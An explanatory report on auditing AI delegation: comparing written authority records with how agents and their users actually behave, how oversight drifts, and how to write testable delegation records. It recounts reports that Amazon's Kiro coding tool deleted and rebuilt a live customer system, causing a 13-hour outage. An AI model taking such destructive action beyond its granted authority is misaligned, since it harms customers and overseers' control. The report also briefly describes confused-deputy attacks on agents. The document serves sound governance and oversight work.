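# Reviewing AI delegation: checking written rules against actual use

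## What it means to delegate work to an AI system, and who answers for it

Companies and public bodies now let AI systems do work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, changing software or paying refunds. Many of them write down what each system may do and who must approve it. A review of AI delegation regularly compares those written rules with what the systems and their users actually do. Official guidance on the subject is new. In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry presented its framework for AI agents (AI systems that act through other software as well as producing text) as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). By 20 May, the framework had reached version 1.5 (IMDA, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

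An incident at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, illustrates what such a review looks for. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let an AI coding tool named Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and a change of this kind would normally need a second person's approval, but this engineer didn't need it. The tool worked with the engineer's own permissions, which Amazon described as "broader permissions than expected".

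Amazon disputes much of the story. It says the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. It also says that the incident affected only one service in one region and that it received no customer inquiries. TechTarget pointed out that the company neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. For a reviewer, whether the AI was to blame is secondary, because on both accounts someone had wider access than the company expected, and AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use) only afterwards.

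### Delegation, its record and its owner

In this report, a *delegation* is an organisation's decision to let an AI system do a defined piece of work or make a defined kind of decision. Researchers who study individual users define it more loosely. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for instance, treats delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. That works for one person and one assistant, but in an organisation the authority belongs to the organisation, so whoever hands it over must be entitled to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) come closer to the organisational sense in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that delegation requires more than splitting a task into parts and passing them on, because it also assigns responsibility and authority and therefore brings accountability for the outcome.

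The *delegation record* is the document in which the organisation states what it delegated, within what limits, with what human approval, and who answers for the result. The *register* is the organisation's list of its AI systems and their delegation records. The *accountable owner* is the named person who must explain a delegation, answer for its results and be able to stop it.

Owning a system and delegating to it are separate, and they can last for different lengths of time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who owns a software agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's right to trade lapses automatically at the end of that period, but Alice still owns it and answers for what it did. The paper implements this with cryptographic credentials, but a plain document can also record the owner, the limit and the end date.

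### Six levels of authority

The *authority level* is how much a system may do on its own. The table illustrates all six levels with refunds in an online shop.

| Authority level | What the system may do | Refunds in an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at specified data | It finds the order and the delivery date |
| Draft | Prepare something that a person edits and uses | It writes a reply, which a clerk corrects and sends |
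| Recommend | Propose a decision that a person takes | It proposes refusing the refund, and the clerk decides |
| Act after approval | Carry out an action once a person has agreed | It pays the refund when the clerk clicks "approve" |
| Act and report | Carry out an action and tell a person afterwards | It pays refunds under £30 and sends the supervisor a daily list |
| Act without report | Carry out an action and tell nobody | It pays refunds under £5, and nobody receives a list |

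A level applies to a task, so one system can have several levels at once. *Who gave your AI agent authority?* (2026), an unsigned guide for practitioners, gives the example of a customer-support agent that may read tickets, draft replies and recommend labels, but needs approval to send a reply or promise a refund. A system often has no single level, and a record that gives it one is probably too coarse.

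Graded scales like this are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer the closest current equivalent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An organisation can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. If they are right, an organisation can't explain a system's wider freedom by saying that the model improved, because either someone decided to grant that freedom or it grew without anyone deciding.

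The six levels divide the top of the scale more finely than Feng and colleagues do. Their observer can monitor the agent, but the role does not specify whether the agent must report to anyone. This matters a lot to a reviewer, because errors at the level "act without report" are found only if somebody looks for them.

The levels do not measure how bad a mistake would be. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a separate property of the task. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is easy to undo, while sending the email or deleting the database is not. "Act and report" may suit a £20 refund, since the shop can absorb the occasional error and correct the rule. If an agent deletes a live environment at the same level, the report comes too late to prevent the damage. *Who gave your AI agent authority?* gives irreversible actions a separate level. Assessing reversibility separately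 from the level seems cleaner, because an action's reversibility stays the same whether or not a person approves it first.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Reading data and acting on it need separate decisions. Software platforms tend to blur the two, because one connection to a customer database often grants the right both to view records and to change them. An agent that may look up a customer's address should not change it unless someone has decided that it may. Reading can also do harm, so the support agent in the guide may see the current ticket and the product documents but not payment details. Permissions can be as narrow as read-only access to specific rows of a table, an example that Tomašev and colleagues give.

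Permission also differs from authority. *Permission* is what the system's account, keys and settings technically allow it to do. *Authority* is what someone entitled to decide has decided it may do. A system that has authority but lacks permission fails visibly and someone complains, whereas nobody notices when a system has permission but lacks authority, because it still works. According to the Financial Times, the AWS tools inherited the engineer's permissions, so what they could do depended on how someone had set up a human's role, possibly without considering AI tools.

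Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that authentication establishes who is acting but not whether that actor should still be acting under a given grant at a given moment. Outsiders can also exploit permissions an agent doesn't need. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into misusing its valid credentials, and an agent that reads incoming emails or web pages is exposed to this attack.

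Amazon's objection is partly right, because over-broad access is an old problem and people cause outages with it too. One engineer quoted by TechTarget made the same argument but drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not AI is involved. An agent also works faster than a person and lacks a natural stopping point. Bucci and colleagues observe that a person who loses authority in the middle of a task stops, while an agent with no way to escalate carries on.

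A system's permissions alone do not show how closely anyone supervises it. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. A reviewer who looks only at access rights will rank the second as the greater worry and may never ask who checks the first one's work.

### Who answers

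"Accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) proposed a narrower definition that a reviewer can test. He was writing about European public institutions, but the definition also works well in other settings. He defined accountability as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*, which is the person or body to whom the account is due, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

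Scholars dispute the last element, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees because he thinks the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely passing on information. Nobody has to suffer anything in the particular case, and the consequences can be informal or even favourable. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability, because an organisation can publish everything and still have no particular forum that examines it. A dashboard of AI activity does not meet his definition of accountability if no one has the job of questioning it.

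An AI system also fails this test. It can produce an explanation when asked, but as Bucci and colleagues point out, only the person or institution behind an agent can be sanctioned. Bovens would accept an organisation as the actor, but that is too vague inside an organisation, because a department that answers collectively tends to answer through whoever happens to be present. In *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), the UK accountancy body ICAEW wants internal auditors to be able to trace AI-influenced decisions to named roles with authority and responsibility. It also claims that over 60 percent of organisations using AI report no clear documentation of who is accountable for AI-driven decisions, but it names no survey, so the figure is best left out of any argument.

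Three conditions for intentional automation follow fairly directly from Bovens's definition:

- Someone decided it. An owner cannot justify a delegation that nobody chose; the most he or she can do is describe how it came about.
- Someone checks it. A forum that never learns what the system did has nothing to ask about.
- Someone can stop it. Without that power, an adverse judgement changes nothing about the work.

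The definition of an accountable owner should include the power to stop the system. This goes slightly beyond Bovens, who does not require actors to control everything they answer for. But a manager who can explain a system and can't switch it off will end up taking the blame for choices that other people keep making. Where no one can show who authorised the work, who checks it or who can stop it, the result is *unaccountable automation*. Someone's recollection that the former head of operations agreed to the work, however confident, is not evidence of authorisation.

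A record made beforehand also protects the account people give afterwards. In March, Fortune (2026) described another dispute at Amazon, over a series of outages. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC that reference disappeared before the meeting on the incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of the outages involved AI and that the cause lay elsewhere. It may well be right, but outsiders have little evidence beyond competing accounts written afterwards.

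### How record and practice come apart

A *mismatch* is any difference between the delegation record and practice, whichever of the two is at fault. It takes three forms.

People sometimes delegate work to AI without any record of it, as when a sales team pastes customer emails into a chatbot that nobody approved. ICAEW calls this "shadow" use and describes it as widespread, even in organisations with formal AI programmes. The people involved often mean no harm and may be doing good work, but no one has decided on the limits or is in a position to answer for the result.

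**A record that practice does not follow.** The AWS case is an example if the rule required a second approval and the engineer's role bypassed it. Practice can also be stricter than the record. For example, the shop's record might let the system pay refunds under £30 on its own, while the clerks still check every one. That mismatch may be sensible, since the clerks may have noticed something that the record's author missed. The next section covers why practice changes.

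A register may list a system that is no longer used. Sometimes the entry is just untidy record-keeping, but people can also stop using a system without closing its accounts. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for valid credentials that go on authorising actions after their purpose has ended. If the shop replaced its refund system in spring and the old one can still reach the payment service in autumn, the stale entry in the register leads a reviewer to it.

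### Internal audit, the three lines and the two ways a control can fail

Organisations already have people whose job is to compare rules with practice. Internal audit gives independent assurance and advice on how well an organisation manages its risks. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, the first line runs the activity and manages its risks day to day. The second line supplies expertise, monitors and challenges. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. In the online shop, customer service runs the refund system, a risk team sets and monitors the £30 limit, and internal audit checks the work of both.

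Under the model, the board delegates responsibility to management but remains ultimately accountable for governance. A manager who delegates work to a software agent remains accountable in much the same way. Auditors also decline to give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible, so an audit team that wrote the delegation records should not certify them.

Auditors examine *controls*, which are actions people take to manage a risk, such as an approval or a spending cap. A control can fail in its design or in its operation. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, gives the usual account of the difference. Auditors test the design by asking whether the control would prevent or detect errors if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. They test the operation by asking whether people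 do carry it out that way, and whether those people have the necessary authority and competence.

If the screen shows the clerk who approves refunds only the amount and the customer's name, the design is faulty, because even a diligent clerk could not spot a refund for an order that never existed. If the screen shows everything and the clerk approves forty refunds at a time without reading them, the design may be sound, but the operation has failed. The first case calls for a better screen, and the second perhaps for fewer cases or another clerk. The AWS incident, as the Financial Times reported it, looks more like a design failure, because the engineer's role did not require a second approver.

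The standard was written for financial statements, and its tests apply to AI systems only by analogy. But one rule applies unchanged: asking people whether a control works is never sufficient evidence that it does.

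## How practice moves away from the written rule

A delegation record can be accurate on the day its owner signs it and wrong a year later, even if nobody has knowingly broken a rule. *Drift* is a gradual change in what an AI system does, or in how people supervise it, that happens without a decision by anyone with authority over it. It usually consists of small steps that each look reasonable to the person taking them. Drift has at least six common routes, and a reviewer who knows them knows which logs, settings and staff lists to check. One of the six, a vendor's update, isn't gradual and can change in a day what users would take months to change.

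### Trust grows and people stop approving each step

A new user of an AI agent tends to approve each action before the agent takes it. After a few weeks without trouble, the approvals start to feel like a waste of time. The user stops reviewing one kind of action, then several, and finally lets the agent act without approval.

The best figures on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.

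Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise agents. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad step beforehand, while those who have stopped approving steps have to catch mistakes as they happen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) supports this with interviews of 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. It found that developers restricted the agent before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards. A log of approvals would miss most of this oversight. But the developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

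The figures leave room for doubt. Anthropic gives both rates as averages over everyone at a given level of experience, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who stopped approving. All the users in the approval figures had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that software is unusually easy to check. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have just been setting up the product as they liked it. In a separate sample of actions by customers' own agents, Anthropic estimated that people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so the hardest work may get the least supervision.

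In the session logs, the share of sessions without manual approval climbs month by month. Interruptions and later corrections in the same logs suggest that people still supervise in another way. If approvals fall and nothing takes their place, people have probably stopped supervising. In either case, a record that requires a person to approve each action is wrong, because the authority level has moved from "act after approval" to "act and report" at best.

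### Permissions pile up

Surplus permissions stay in place because nobody notices them. In Claude Code, they build up when a user tires of approving the same command and clicks "don't ask again", which saves a rule that stays in force after the task ends.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is about as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, as the sums suggest, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every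 five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the prompts, and didn't separate company users from hobbyists. Some of the sessions may also have been harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) describes bypassing as something developers generally do only in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. A reviewer would want to know how many of an organisation's own bypassed sessions ran in such an environment.

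This is probably the easiest route to trace, because a saved rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. The reviewer can list the rules and account rights in force and check which current task needs each one. It also helps to know when the organisation became able to prevent broad permissions. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that administrators could now stop users of Copilot tools from skipping permission prompts. A company that had banned skipping prompts in writing before then may have had no central setting to enforce the ban.

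### The vendor changes the product

Until the summer of 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file change and shell command. In March, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which an automated check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. Help Net Security reported that on the Team plan, an administrator had to approve the mode before anyone could use it. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) noted in *PSA*.

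Suppose a firm on the Team plan has written in its delegation record that the coding agent runs a command only after the developer approves it. On 13 August that was true. The next day, a developer who had never touched the settings opened a new session, and the agent ran commands that only the automated check had examined. The record was now false, though nobody at the firm had chosen the change. An administrator who did nothing in March kept manual approval, but that was no longer the case in August.

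The accountable owner now answers for an automated check that they did not choose and may never have heard of. That check may well be the better control, though, and a later section covers Anthropic's experiment on whether people notice dangerous requests.

On the Team plan, nothing changed where an administrator had already set a default in the central settings. On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic's API, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms, auto mode stayed off unless the customer turned it on. In August, Anthropic planned to extend the new default to all of these within about a month. On 22 October it was still telling Enterprise administrators to expect an email before the change reached their organisations, so the August timetable had evidently slipped. An Enterprise customer can't tell its current default from these announcements and has to check the setting.

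The same vendor has also merged its chat assistant with Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, though a register might list the two separately. When a task requires running code or working with files, the conversation moves into a cloud session without the user switching modes. Anthropic set the merged version to turn on by default for existing Enterprise customers on 16 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026). For Team customers the date is 1 December unless an owner keeps it off, and even then the separate products disappear on 1 February 2027, according to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*. The merged version needs a setting that lets Claude run code in the cloud, but it doesn't need Cowork to be on. An organisation that had deliberately switched Cowork off could therefore still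 end up with much of what Cowork does.

A new model can move practice away from the written rule even if every setting stays the same. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask its user a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If a later model asks less often, people will have fewer occasions to step in.

Some evidence of this route is outside the organisation, in the vendor's notices and release notes. A reviewer can compare their dates with the date of the record, and the model version in the logs with the assessed version. The reviewer can also open a new account with no personal settings to quickly see what the product now does by default. A vendor's notice is also an obvious reason to review early.

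### Volume outgrows the reviewers

A rule that a person must check every case is written for a certain number of cases. When an AI system multiplies that number and the organisation adds few reviewers, each reviewer first reads faster, then reads only what looks unusual, and finally approves cases without reading them. Every case still has an approval on file, so the records look the same as before.

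*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

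Monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI use increased output about 1.5 times, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The raw volume matters more for oversight, since reviewers face every pull request whatever caused it. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

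| Share of all pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through automated review and approval. That was a decision, so it counts as drift only if the person who made it didn't have the authority to, or if the practice began without anyone quite deciding on it.

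Meanwhile, the usual quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change ("reverts") declined slightly. The merge rate can't show a manager that the lighter review did no harm, because it measures what reviewers let through and would be high if they approved everything.

Reverts are better evidence because they come after the review. If reviewers had let through much more bad code, developers would have had to undo more of it. He and his colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes within a week. Developers opened more fixes, but new features increased by almost the same margin, so they were probably just busier. This evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does little to rule out slower damage, such as undiscovered faults or code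 that nobody understands well enough to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were now reading the code closely.

One company with generous AI budgets is weak evidence about others, but broader data show the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests up to June 2026 from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By then, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests made with AI and to 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made together with AI closed without explicit review.

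It is less clear that reviewers neglect AI's work in particular. In the 224 organisations, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones. He and colleagues also found about 9% more comments on AI-written changes after adjusting for author, month and size. Reviewers may have less attention for all changes, in which case sampling only the AI's output will miss part of the effect.

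When practice moves away from the written rule, cases per reviewer go up, and written comments, rejections or minutes per case go down. A count of approvals alone does not show these changes.

### Owners leave and temporary measures stay

When the owner of the refund system changes jobs, the personnel department closes that person's account. The system has its own account, so it keeps running. The successor inherits the team and perhaps a folder, but not the reasons for the £30 limit or the knowledge of how to switch the system off. If the record names a job title instead of a person, the lack of an informed owner is harder to spot, because someone always holds the title, even if they don't know the system exists.

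A reviewer can compare the owners in the register with the current staff list in an afternoon. It is more revealing to check when each owner last did anything about the system, such as changing a limit, questioning a report or refusing a request. If that was two years ago, the person may be its owner in name only.

Pilot projects become permanent in a similar way. A pilot gets light controls because it is small, short and closely watched. It goes well, other teams ask to join, and the planned end date passes without a review. By then the system may be handling a hundred times the original volume under controls designed for a trial.

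Emergency measures also move practice away from the written rule when they stay in place after the emergency. During a Christmas backlog, a manager lets the system pay refunds up to £100 without approval for two weeks. The backlog clears, but the higher limit stays because restoring the old one would mean more work for the clerks and slower refunds for customers, and no one has a reason to bring it up. The signs are end dates that have passed, settings labelled "temporary" and exceptions whose reason no longer applies. A permission that expires automatically, like the one Alice gave her trading agent, prevents this because someone has to ask to extend it.

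### Two older theories of drift

Two well-known studies of disasters explain why careful people produce such patterns. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Snook calls the slow separation of local practice from written procedure *practical drift*. Planners write rules for times when units depend closely on each other. On most days they don't, so each unit adapts the rules to its own work, usually with good reason, while assuming that the others still follow the original ones. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly do depend on each other. In Iraq, the helicopter crews habitually stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters, so the pilots could not hear one another.

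The online shop could fail in the same way. The clerks might stop reading small refunds because they believe the risk team watches the totals, while the risk team stops watching the totals because it believes the clerks read every refund. Each team has sensibly cut work that it thought the other was covering, but now nobody checks the small refunds. A reviewer can find this by asking each team what it relies on the others to do, then checking whether they do it.

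Diane Vaughan described a different mechanism in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 with seven people on board. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. When it did, they analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights came back with similar or somewhat worse damage, and each safe return made it look more normal. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that people had largely followed the procedures and documented what they did, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly broke the rules.

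In Snook's case, practice changed while the rule stayed the same, so a reviewer can detect the drift by comparing the two. In Vaughan's case, the official standard changed as well, so the written record and practice may agree at every step. A reviewer can then detect the drift only by looking at the sequence of versions, for example if the refund limit went from £30 to £50 to £80, each time on the grounds that nothing had gone wrong so far.

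A record of 100 good sessions is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If an agent does serious harm in one session out of 1,000, and sessions are independent, the chance of 100 sessions without serious harm is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. A user with that record knows that the agent isn't terrible, but can't yet tell whether it is safe or will do serious damage within the next few years.

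### Where the comparison with accidents is weak

Both books trace a disaster back to its causes. Neither can show how often drift ends badly, because people don't write such books about organisations whose shortcuts were harmless or turned out to be improvements. Some drift is learning, as it may be with the clerks who still check every small refund.

Both accidents also happened in what the sociologist Charles Perrow called *tightly coupled* systems, in which a failure in one part quickly affects the others and leaves no time to intervene. A lot of AI work is less tightly coupled. A draft reply waits until a clerk reads it, and a team can reverse a bad software change. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of customers' agents were irreversible, though it relied on its own model to judge. In such work, drift is more likely to slowly reduce quality than to cause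 an accident, so the absence of accidents is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

The people in both books changed their own habits over several years. The theories are of little help when a vendor switches a default, because the customer has no habits to examine.

The comparison fits best where an agent can act on live systems faster than anyone can stop it, as in the 13-hour interruption at AWS. A reviewer therefore needs to judge coupling separately for each delegation, based on how far an error could spread before someone noticed and whether anyone could then undo it.

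## Writing a delegation record that can be checked

A reviewer can test practice only against statements precise enough to be proved false. Such statements are hard to write. According to the foreword of the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do.

A rule is testable if two reviewers, working separately from the same logs, would agree on whether a given case broke it. "The agent handles small refunds" is not testable, because one reviewer may accept €80 as small and the other may not. Organisations can use such wording with people because a new clerk asks a colleague what "small" means. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that automated systems lack this kind of judgement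 and act as far as their rules allow. That is probably too strong for current agents, which do sometimes stop to ask. But an agent that settles on its own meaning of "small", even a sensible one, sets a limit that the accountable owner never decided.

### The refund agent, an invented example

A fictional retailer uses an AI agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a week. The agent may pay refunds of up to €100 without approval, needs a staff member's approval for those above €100 and up to €500, and passes anything larger to a person. It may not pay refunds to accounts under fraud review. The head of customer service owns the delegation and reviews it every six months.

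A reviewer could not apply that paragraph to every case, though most managers would accept it as a clear rule. A refund of exactly €100 falls under two rules. "Alone" leaves open whether the agent must tell anyone afterwards. Two €90 refunds on the same order are each under the limit but together exceed it. It is also unclear whether a staff member may approve a payment to an account under fraud review.

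The right-hand column below is version 1 of the retailer's full record. The middle column gives the vague wording that a hurried author might have used instead.

| Field | Vague wording | The refund agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Task and purpose | "Help customers with refunds" | Decide and pay refunds for goods bought in the online shop and returned within 30 days, as shown by a warehouse scan. Complaints, exchanges and goodwill payments go to staff. Expected volume: 2,000 requests a week. |
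| Authority level | "Works autonomously with human oversight" | Up to €100.00: act and report, with a list of payments to the refunds team leader every working day. €100.01 to €500.00: act after approval. Above €500.00: read only, and pass the request to the refunds team. |
| Limits | "Small refunds only" | Amounts include delivery charges and add up all refunds on the same order. Without approval, the agent pays at most €250 to one customer in 30 days and €15,000 in total per day. Requests beyond either figure go to staff. |
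| Prohibited actions | "No suspicious payments" | The agent never pays an account that is under fraud review at the moment of payment, even with approval. It never pays to a card or account other than the one used for the purchase. It never changes customer details. |
| Tools and data | "Access to the systems it needs" | It reads orders, return scans and fraud status. It writes only to the payment service's refund function and to the customer's own ticket. |
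| Required approvals | "A human approves larger refunds" | A trained member of the refunds team approves each refund separately, with the order, the return scan and the customer's reason on screen. If nobody decides within two working days, the agent does not pay and the team leader takes over the request. |
| Accountable owner and deputy | "Customer service" | Ingrid Maas, head of customer service. Deputy: Tom Verhoef, refunds team leader. Either can switch off the agent's access to the payment service. |
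| Evidence to be logged | "Appropriate logs" | For each request: order number, amount, time, model version, fraud status at payment, and outcome. For each approval: the approver, when the request appeared on screen and when they decided. The IT department keeps the log for two years, and customer service cannot edit it. |
| Conditions that suspend the delegation | "Suspended if problems arise" | Payments stop after any payment to an account under fraud review, while the fraud status is unavailable, or if the log shows a model version that the owner has not accepted. The refunds team handles all requests until the owner restarts the agent in writing. |
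| Review and expiry | "Reviewed regularly" | In force from 1 January 2026. Review by 30 June 2026, or earlier if a week brings more than 3,000 requests. The right to pay ends on 31 July 2026 unless the owner signs a new version. When the agent retires, IT deletes its accounts the same day. |

### Limits and purpose

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. If the agent wrongly paid €100 on every request, it would pay out €200,000 in a week without exceeding its authority. The daily cap of €15,000 reduces that to €105,000, which is still a lot, but the agent would probably reach the cap on the first day and someone would ask why.

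Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets a similar cap for its payroll agent. IMDA includes the case in Singapore's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that names the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The ceiling is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Refunds vary more than salaries, so the retailer needs a larger margin.

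The record should divide the work more finely than into reading and acting. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, makes this case for a billing support agent that can easily move from reading an account to drafting a reply, sending it and waiving a fee. The article proposes a "delegation contract", an internal authorisation record with no legal force. Its main argument is that AI ability is uneven, so success at one step is weak evidence about the next. The evidence for this is an experiment in which GPT-4 helped management consultants with some tasks but made them less accurate on another that looked similar. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones will fail at different tasks, but the argument requires only that they still fail at some unexpected ones. For the retailer, this means that six good months of refunds on returned goods do not qualify the agent to decide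 goodwill payments.

Purpose is the hardest field to make testable, but the record still needs it. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of an agent authorized to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, the agent also looks up customers' purchase history, compares it with billing data and searches the complaint logs. Its credentials allow all of this, so a reviewer who has only a list of permitted systems will find nothing wrong. A stated purpose gives the reviewer a reason to ask whether anyone wanted an agent that drafts replies to read the complaint logs. Reviewers might still disagree about the answer, so the record needs the list of permitted systems as well.

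### Approvals, owners and evidence

Someone has to choose the amount above which the agent needs approval, because general guidance doesn't set one. IMDA's framework gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that should require a person's approval, but also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount. A retailer that promised only to follow the framework could defend either requiring approval for an €80 refund or letting the agent issue it without approval.

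Whoever writes the record should also check whether people can realistically do the approvals it requires. Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for 30%. It doesn't touch the other 10%, which include security changes. Suppose 300 of the retailer's weekly requests fall between €100 and €500. At three minutes each, approving them takes 15 hours a week. If the refunds team doesn't have those hours, it won't be able to follow the approval rule even at the start.

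IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a department, which does not identify an accountable owner precisely enough. Holmström's template requires a named manager and a business owner's signature. For agents that act on their own, it also requires signatures from a technical reviewer and someone from risk, legal, compliance or security. Four signatures show who examined what, but they also let each signatory blame the other three. The retailer's record therefore names one owner, and a deputy for when she is away.

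The log needs as much thought as the limits. An account can go from under fraud review to cleared within days. If the log stores only the payment, a reviewer who looks up the account in June will see its status in June and can't tell whether the agent broke the rule in February. The retailer therefore logs the status at the moment of payment. Buiting's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, generalises this to the condition that an organisation should not delegate what it cannot monitor.

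Holmström adds a requirement that certain evidence exist before the agent acts. The billing agent may send a standard reply only if the invoice matches the ledger and the policy text has been approved. The refund agent may pay only if a warehouse scan shows that the goods came back. Without the scan, the agent could refund €60 for goods that were never returned, and the payment would look correct in the log.

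### Stopping the agent

A review date sets when people should look at the delegation, and an expiry date ends it if they don't. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority generally last only for a set time or session.

If the agent stops, staff have to handle the 2,000 weekly requests themselves. At three minutes each, that takes 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time employees. A retailer that has moved those people to other work will find it very hard to let the agent stop, and the owner will be tempted to sign the new version without reading it. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do a process by hand once an agent has taken it over. The retailer should find out before January whether the refunds team can handle the requests without the agent.

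Suspension rules also need numbers or plain events. In Holmström's worked example, "override-rate drift" suspends the billing agent and "low confidence" sends a case to a person, but neither has a figure. The article leaves the figures to the organisation, which is reasonable in a template, but an organisation that copies the entries unchanged will have rules that nobody can apply. The retailer's threshold of 3,000 requests a week for an early review is a guess, but it is better than no number because the retailer can correct it at the first review.

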